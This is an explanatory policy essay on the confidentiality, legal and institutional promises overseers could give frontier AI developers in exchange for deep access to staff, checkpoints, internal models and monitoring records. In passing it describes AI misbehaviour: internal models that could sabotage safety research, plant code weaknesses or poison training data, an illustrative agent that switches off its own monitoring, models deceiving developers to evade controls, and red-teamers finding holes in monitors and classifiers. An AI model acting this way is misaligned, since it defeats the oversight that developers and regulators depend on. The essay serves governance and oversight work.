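# What overseers must promise AI developers in exchange for deep transparency

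## What overseers want to see and what developers fear

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An overseer is an outside body that examines whether such a company develops and uses its models safely. It may be a government supervisor with legal powers, a government institute that tests models by agreement, or an independent evaluator working under contract. All of them depend on the developer for most of what they know. Deep transparency means access to the developer's staff and to its non-public models, records and systems. Granting this access carries risks for the developer, which an overseer can reduce by promising in advance how it will handle what it learns.

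### Why published reports and model tests leave gaps

Developers already publish a lot about their models. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and its documents run to hundreds of pages. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, concluded that a long report may still be incomplete.

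Readers of a company's public documents usually cannot tell what is missing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), these documents rarely make clear the exact conditions under which the company ran an evaluation, whether the result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some gaps are visible. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI a zero on explaining how it acquires training data. The system card for its o3 and o4-mini models had a sentence on the subject, but it named only broad sources such as the public internet, partners and users.

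Outsiders can also test models themselves, and since GPT-4 OpenAI has let some of them do so before release. Such tests reveal little about how the company trained the model or how it uses models internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe internal models that do AI research, write training data, evaluate other models and maintain core infrastructure. Even if it never reached a customer, a model with bad aims in one of those jobs could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data.

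### What deep transparency adds

An overseer with deep access can examine five kinds of material that the public does not get:

- Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at stages of its training. By comparing them an evaluator can find out when a bad behaviour appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a related plan: its staff will study whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms.
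- Internal-only models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, their most capable internal models. They included the raw chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes on the way to an answer.
- Monitoring records, meaning the logs and alerts from systems that watch what models do inside the company. Access to the monitoring systems themselves is worth having too. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount.
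- Incident files. Companies announce some incidents, but the file behind an announcement may also hold the logs, the failed fixes and the argument over what went wrong.
- Conversations with staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Interviews with employees matter more than being listed last suggests, because an evaluator who only reads documents has to know which ones to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

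### Who the overseers are and what they can compel

Government supervisors have the strongest powers, though these are narrower than the word "supervisor" implies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents and run its own evaluations, and a code of practice calls for model reports and for notice of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer should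 disclose about its internal deployments.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work largely by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. Government testers found ways around these filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The White House has its own framework for reviewing frontier models. It was still unpublished in September 2026, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to release it.

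An independent evaluator cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its access usually depends on a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, as Brundage and colleagues observe. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. That is correct, but access can still be useful, because an evaluator that can publish, or resign and explain why, has some informal leverage.

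### Where things stood in December 2026

Much of the current access goes back to pledges made over one weekend in September 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, committed Anthropic to giving ongoing, "employee-like" access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and completed models. Amodei cited the precedent of bank supervision, in which government examiners work alongside a bank's employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

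On September 29 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
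2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already had several of the practices in place. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

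Outside evaluators then began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot. Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme, with its narrow scopes and limits on contact with staff, fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord. If so, the accord is weaker than Altman's pledge, and a developer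 can honour it while still withholding a good deal from assessors.

### What a developer expects to lose

Developers have reasons for secrecy, some better than others, and the clearest recent example involves the fear of leaks to rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from rivals serves a commercial interest and, if one worries about a race, a safety interest too.

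Information shared with an overseer can also be stolen if the overseer's security is weaker than the developer's, even if the overseer does nothing else wrong. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using public models, and had later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator's notes on gaps in a company's monitoring would be far more valuable to attackers than such a key.

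Documents that a developer shares with an overseer could be used against the developer in lawsuits. Basu summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If an overseer had copies of such warnings, a company that the models had hacked could ask a court to order the overseer to produce them, and they would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

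Transparency can also expose a developer to penalties. Suppose an examiner reads an incident file and finds a critical incident that the developer did not report to California within the required 15 days. The file proves a violation that the developer could have kept private by refusing access, and SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Use of disclosed information by another agency is harder to foresee, which is perhaps why lawyers dislike it so much. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks. Suppose its researchers gave a government AI institute a frank estimate of those risks. A securities regulator might want to compare the estimate with the prospectus, and the researchers would then have supplied evidence for an inquiry nobody had mentioned to them.

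Granting access has already brought one developer bad publicity. After METR published its findings on Anthropic's research, some people in the field called for new regulation against using AI to build more powerful AI, NPR reports. Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily, and one result was political pressure on its central line of work. The public may well be better off for it, but a rival deciding how much access to grant will still take note.

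Finally, an evaluator who later joined a competitor would still remember what had been redacted from published reports. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's assessors. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

### Which costs are serious

Charnock and colleagues address many of these fears in an April 2026 paper. They think developers can manage most of the risks of disclosing internal deployments by publishing high-level summaries and giving the detail to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. A company worried about revealing its research strategy can tell auditors how an internal model relates to its public ones, then tell the public a little later. It can publish normalised figures for computing power instead of raw ones. Where even a summary might spur rivals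 to race, Charnock and colleagues would keep the information in non-public reports or under non-disclosure agreements.

They take security more seriously and make a useful distinction between kinds of information. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well is of little use to an attacker. Details of specific safeguards, such as the set-up of internal monitoring, could expose weaknesses, so they should be shared only through secure channels.

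The paper's proposals cannot remove the risk that a regulator may find a developer's practices inadequate. Confidential sharing only limits the damage to the developer's public reputation. The paper responds that the developer benefits from learning of its weaknesses early, before they grow into incidents or enforcement actions, and that the law already requires some of the disclosure. This is a good argument that disclosure is worthwhile overall, but it is less likely to persuade the developer's lawyer, who has to weigh a certain disclosure today against an uncertain benefit later. The main text also does not address private lawsuits, reuse of the information by other agencies, or departing staff. Confidential sharing with an overseer, the most important remedy, works only if the overseer can keep the information confidential.

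### Why a power to demand documents is not enough

A legislature could give the overseer a right to every record instead of leaving it to bargain for access. That right would be valuable, since a developer that can refuse everything has little reason to negotiate, but it would cover only what someone has written down. A company that expects its records to be used against it can write fewer of them or send awkward questions through its lawyers. Charnock and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they warn that pressure to publish may discourage a developer from examining its own practices closely, in case it finds something it must then disclose. They add that promising confidentiality can make reviews more open. For AI companies, these effects have so far been argued more than measured.

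Another difficulty is that a duty to report incidents applies only once an incident has occurred. Before then, an engineer may suspect that a monitor is missing things, while the problem is still easy to fix. No statute can easily define such a suspicion, so the overseer hears about it only if the engineer decides to mention it.

Even a complete set of records may be hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. If people with employee-like access and the company's own experts find the material hard to read, an official who has only the documents will do worse. The overseer needs the developer's staff to say which result surprised them and which number they distrust. A law can hardly compel that kind of help, even though it can oblige staff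 to answer questions.

The promises below are aimed at that willingness, one for each cost.

| What the developer fears | The promise that answers it |
|---|---|
| Leaks to rivals | Confidentiality, including protection from freedom-of-information laws, which let the public demand government records unless an exemption applies |
| Theft | Security duties for the overseer, such as reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking no copies |
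| Lawsuits | Legal protection for shared material, so that giving it to an overseer does not open it to private plaintiffs |
| Penalties | A no-penalty window: a period or set of conditions in which a fault that the developer discloses brings no penalty, or a reduced one |
| Use by another agency | A use limitation: information given for one purpose will not serve certain others |
| Bad publicity | Publication terms that give the developer time to correct errors and a right to redact specified information, but no veto over the report |
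| Staff who join a competitor | A cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between the overseer and a company it oversees, and a duty of secrecy that outlasts the job |

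## Choosing a legal form that can hold the promise

A promise to keep a file confidential gives a developer little protection if the next official can drop it or a judge can order the file's release. The promise can take the form of a voluntary pledge, a memorandum of understanding, a contract, a cooperative research agreement (a type of US government agreement) or a statute. A government institute can use any of these except a statute, which the legislature must pass. An independent evaluator can sign a contract but cannot pass a law either.

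### How the forms differ

A pledge is a public statement of what its maker intends to do. It creates no legal duty, and its maker can withdraw it at any time. A memorandum of understanding is a similar statement of intent signed by two parties, usually with a line saying it creates no legal rights. Memoranda are still useful because officials tend to follow what their agency has signed, but a developer whose secrets leak cannot sue for breach of one.

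Independent evaluators normally work under contracts, which courts enforce. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. The evaluator must hold OpenAI's confidential information "in strict confidence" and use it only for the agreed work. Confidential information means anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, as well as the evaluator's own results and the terms of the agreement. The confidentiality of the terms helps explain why outsiders know so little about these contracts. In one excerpt, the duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret.

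If an evaluator broke these terms, OpenAI could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a disclosure. A small nonprofit couldn't pay much in damages, so the court order and the threat of ending access matter more. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a plaintiff outside the agreement can still subpoena the evaluator. OpenAI's terms let the evaluator disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

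Government officials cannot promise more in a contract than the law allows. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, so freedom-of-information law overrides a confidentiality clause that contradicts it. A later Congress can also change the law on which a contract rests. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators promised healthy institutions favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress took that treatment away. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach, which allowed the institutions to claim damages but did not restore the old rules. Damages would not adequately compensate a developer whose training methods had reached a rival, although the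 prospect of paying them might make an agency more careful.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a US agency make a firmer promise. Congress created the form in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with companies. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money. Under the governing statute, the agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company during the research. The agency may also protect the results of the joint work for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests, if those results would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. An ordinary contract cannot provide this protection. Companies can also enforce these agreements. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that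 the Air Force had breached one by disclosing a company's proprietary data. The main limit is that CRADAs exist for research, so an agency would struggle to fit an inspection into one.

A statute binds officials even if they have signed nothing, and it lasts through a change of government until the legislature amends it. It can also bind those outside the bargain, such as courts and other agencies, which is why bank supervisors rely on statutes and regulations to protect what they learn from banks. The developer's remedies for a breach depend on how the statute is drafted. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it. They can instead bring a reverse-FOIA (Freedom of Information Act) suit, which asks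 a court to review and block an agency's decision to release their information.

| Form | Who is bound | What can undo it | The developer's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody, legally | Its maker, at any time | Complain in public or stop cooperating |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody, legally | Either side, or a new government | Stop cooperating |
| Contract | Those who sign it | A court can order disclosure; a legislature can override it, though a government party may then owe damages | Damages, and against a private evaluator a court order |
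| Cooperative research agreement | The agency and the company, with a statute behind the confidentiality terms | Congress; either side can usually end the work, but information already shared stays protected | Damages, or a reverse-FOIA suit |
| Statute | Everyone it covers, including officials who never agreed to it | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Whatever the statute provides, plus court review of an agency's decisions |

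### What developers and governments agreed from 2023 to 2026

In the earliest arrangements, the developers made the promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These included having outsiders test their models, protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to copy it) and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments contained no confidentiality terms for what the companies shared.

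*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

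The 17% measures disclosure more than security, because the companies had never promised to publish most of this evidence and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their stronger criticism is that the White House obtained public commitments without creating any way to monitor them, and that the wording was often too vague to show what would count as keeping them. The commitments did outlive the administration that obtained them, but there was no need to revoke them because they created no duty that a court could enforce.

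In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new policy as aiming to win the AI race, particularly against China, and to remove regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

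So one signature ended the duty to report, but reports that companies had already filed could remain confidential. The Defense Production Act itself forbids disclosure of information collected under its investigative powers if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. Wilful disclosure is a crime. A developer that had reported under those powers in 2024 therefore kept its protection, which had never depended on Biden's order. An overseer drafting a promise should likewise want confidentiality to rest on a more durable legal instrument than the one that creates the reporting programme.

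Meanwhile the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was getting access by agreement. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and testing continued that year, including the work on the two companies' safeguards. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which MeriTalk identifies as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new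 government could ask for different terms without breaking the memoranda, and a developer that wanted good relations with Washington had little reason to refuse.

The public knows only the outline of what CAISI and the companies agreed:

- CAISI may evaluate models before release and afterwards, and may do other research with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
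- Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.
- Tests may take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

The announcement contains no clause on confidentiality, liability, how long CAISI keeps what it receives, or how either side can leave. It also does not give the legal form, so a reader cannot tell whether the statute on cooperative research agreements protects the files. NIST knows such agreements well, having required members of its AI safety consortium to sign one. A developer's lawyer should worry most about the involvement of other agencies, because a promise that CAISI signs for itself may not bind an official from another department who sits in on a test.

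The UK's institute has no statutory powers either. Britain founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers accepted that governments should have a role in testing new models. It has since arranged access to models with each company separately. The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025), but these set out broad aims for cooperation and are not contracts. The government has not published the detailed terms on which the institute receives models.

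British law protects a developer's confidences better than the memoranda do. Under section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body may refuse to release information it received from someone who could successfully sue for breach of confidence over the release. A duty of confidence can arise without a contract. If an official accepts a file and replies in writing that the institute will keep it confidential, that reply therefore has legal value even if the memorandum behind the exchange is not binding.

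The White House accord of September 2026 returned to the weakest legal form. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which is one of the accord's points, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each auditor will need a contract, but the accord does not specify what the contract's confidentiality clause should contain.

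### Can a US agency withhold a file it received voluntarily?

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an incident file about an internal AI agent that switched off part of its own monitoring. No law required the developer to share the file, and the only agreement between the developer and CAISI is a memorandum. A journalist then asks for the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

CAISI would turn to Exemption 4 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from a person (which includes a company). For decades the courts disagreed about what "confidential" meant, and one of the main cases involved safety reports much like this one.

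After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected frank accounts of safety problems at their plants and shared them among the utilities. The institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent. In 1984 a public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports. The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release that kind of information to the public.

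The group reasonably countered that the commission could have ordered the utilities to hand over the reports, and so should not have treated them as voluntary. The court answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that the rule left no objective check on officials and companies who found it convenient to call a document confidential. Her objection is serious for AI, where the public has an obvious interest in incident files. But the majority's reasoning fits an overseer that depends on candour, and *Critical Mass* remains the closest thing American law has to a precedent for voluntary safety reports by AI developers.

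For information that companies had to provide, most courts kept a stricter test and asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The court held, six to three, that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gave no assurance.

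An overseer can easily settle that point. If CAISI gives a written assurance when it receives the file, the file meets both of the Supreme Court's conditions. The promise then has legal effect even in a non-binding memorandum, because it is evidence that the exemption applies.

Four weak points remain:

1. The file has to be "commercial". In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023) the Washington appeals court held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. Logs showing how a product failed probably qualify. A researcher's private estimate of the chance of human extinction might not.
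2. Since 2016 an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from release, unless another law forbids the disclosure. A New York appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. That is easy to show for a monitoring gap that is still open and harder for one that the developer closed a year ago.
3. The agency must release any part of the file that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts.
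4. Exemption 4 covers what CAISI obtains from the developer. CAISI's own report on the incident is government work, and the exemption reaches only those passages that would reveal the developer's information. A different exemption covers drafts and internal advice but generally not final decisions. A cooperative research agreement would close much of this gap for five years.

CAISI could therefore probably withhold most of the file. The developer would also normally get a warning before any release, because a 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies and hear their objections. That order is another protection a president could revoke alone. This analysis covers only requests from the public. The Freedom of Information Act does not let an agency withhold anything from Congress, and Exemption 4 does not by itself defeat a subpoena or stop another agency from using the file.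 Lau and colleagues report, for example, that Florida has gone to court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and a state in such a case would want documents like this one.

### What existing statutes protect

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the broadest confidentiality clause now in force for AI oversight. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, and it protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Other articles expressly extend it to the documents that developers of general-purpose models must supply. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Few promises to developers go as far as this duty to delete, because a deleted file can no longer leak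 or reach another agency.

Article 78 has exceptions. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and they must still supply information that national criminal law requires. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Trade secrets are not protected where EU trade secrets law makes an exception, such as for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The public can also request the Commission's documents under the EU's access law, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Even so, a developer harmed by an unlawful release could seek damages in the EU courts, and removing Article 78 would take new legislation.

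California's SB 53 protects less. It exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and certain reports from employees. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
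- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agent that switched off its monitoring might well fall under the last of these. If so, the developer would have been required to report the incident to California, whatever it chose to share with CAISI.

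The report can be brief. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives it, asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether internal use of a model was involved. The exemption covers this mandatory report but does not clearly cover the logs, interviews and failed fixes that a developer might volunteer afterwards. Those could be withheld only under general exemptions in the records law, so the statute protects deep transparency much less firmly than required reporting.

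The exemption also does not stop the Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general from passing incident reports and risk summaries to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the statute does not limit what the recipients do with the material. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will also publish an annual report on incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form.

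A developer also has trouble judging what a shared file might prove against it. SB 53 allows penalties when a company breaks its own published safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Such vague wording may protect a company in court, but it also leaves an honest company unsure whether sharing a file would mean admitting a violation.

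California may soon have to revisit these clauses. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that in November 2026 the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories. A monitor inside a laboratory would see far more than the three kinds of document that SB 53 now exempts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

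### What the three bills in Congress would add

Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026, but members had proposed three bills. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the bills, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest published terms on confidentiality, at least in the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to PolicyRisk, that version would exempt assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act once the regulator has them. The exemption is wider than SB 53's because it also covers the reports' supporting materials. The regulator would have 180 days to set up a confidential channel for incident reports. Developers could keep sensitive material out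 of public documents while giving the regulator unredacted copies.

The July version also required an annual independent audit. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the redacted audit report would go to the public, the regulator, the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. Some of these recipients are officials whose job includes suing companies. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan released a revised bill in November, which sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The July confidentiality terms may have changed in that revision, so they need checking before anyone relies on them. The wording of a federal secrecy clause also matters, because a clause enacted after October 2009 counts as a separate exemption from the Freedom of Information Act only if it expressly cites the paragraph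 of the Act that allows such exemptions.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2 (Targeted News Service). It needs a confidentiality clause more than the other two do, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see far more than any report contains. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties, emergency powers to stop a dangerous model and "due process", but not how the government would protect what it learned. Beyer invited further comment on the bill, so developers and overseers can still ask for such a clause.

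Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A regulator that can refuse a licence can easily get documents, but it may find it harder to get engineers to speak candidly, because volunteering a doubt about a model could delay its release. A secrecy clause would not address engineers' fear of causing such a delay.

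None of these bills protects a file that a developer hands over today. Until one passes, a US agency that wants voluntary incident files would do best to give a written assurance of confidentiality with every transfer and, where the work is genuinely research, to use a cooperative research agreement.

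## Promising confidentiality

An agency that promises a developer confidentiality must decide what the promise covers, who else may see the material, and what to do when a court demands it. US bank supervisors have worked on these questions for decades, and their rules are the fullest model available to an AI overseer. Three federal agencies examine banks for financial soundness: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). According to Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, examiners visit every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones, and supervisors keep offices inside the largest. The examiners write a report and rate the bank from one (the best) to five, and both the report and the rating are kept from the public.

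### What counts as secret, and who owns it

Lawyers call this material confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), 12 CFR Part 261, defines it as nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against a financial institution. It includes examination reports, ratings, letters between examiners and the bank, and anything derived from them. If a bank's board minutes repeat an examiner's criticism, that passage is confidential too. The other agencies have similar rules.

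A bank keeps control of documents it wrote for its own purposes. In a proposal to revise its rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan. The copy that the bank gives to examiners is confidential, but the copy on the bank's computer is still an ordinary document. AI overseers should make the same distinction. Without it, a developer that had shared an incident log with its overseer might need the overseer's permission to show the log to its own customers, or might use the overseer's confidentiality rules as an excuse to withhold it.

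A bank's examination report remains the Federal Reserve's property even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may show it to outsiders only as Part 261 allows or with written permission from the Board's general counsel. The bank needs no permission to share it with its lawyers and auditors or, for business purposes, with its own and its affiliates' staff. Other contractors may see it if their work requires it and they have agreed in writing to keep it confidential. The bank must keep a record of what it gives these contractors.

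A bank may not advertise even a perfect rating, because its supervisor controls that information. OpenAI's testing agreements instead give control to OpenAI, since they treat even the evaluator's own results as OpenAI's confidential information. A bank supervisor would never accept that term, because it would let the bank decide what happened to the supervisor's findings.

### How well the secrecy holds up

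Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act lets bank supervisors refuse public requests for anything "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports". It is much stronger than Exemption 4, which covers commercial information from companies, because the agency does not have to show that the information is commercial and can withhold the examiners' own reports as well as the bank's documents. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington read Exemption 8 broadly, reasoning that publishing frank criticism could start a run on a sound bank and that banks would cooperate less with examiners if they expected publication. Two years later, in *Gregory v. FDIC*, the court applied the exemption to a bank that had already failed.

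As with Exemption 4, an agency using Exemption 8 must still show that it foresees harm from release, and this has weakened the exemption somewhat. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a journalist wanted a report on HSBC's money-laundering controls, which an outside monitor had written after the bank settled a criminal case. The Washington appeals court sent the dispute back to the trial judge to examine more closely whether releasing all or part of the report would cause foreseeable harm. Exemption 8 covers only reports for agencies that supervise financial institutions, so Congress would have to write an equivalent for an AI overseer.

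Someone suing a bank can bypass freedom-of-information law by subpoenaing the bank or its supervisor. Supervisors then rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges developed. It protects examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual information. The privilege belongs to the supervisor, so the bank cannot waive it.

A judge can override the privilege for good cause. The Washington appeals court approved a five-part test for deciding this in 1992. The judge considers how relevant the material is, whether the plaintiff could get the evidence elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether officials will become timid if their candid views are disclosed.

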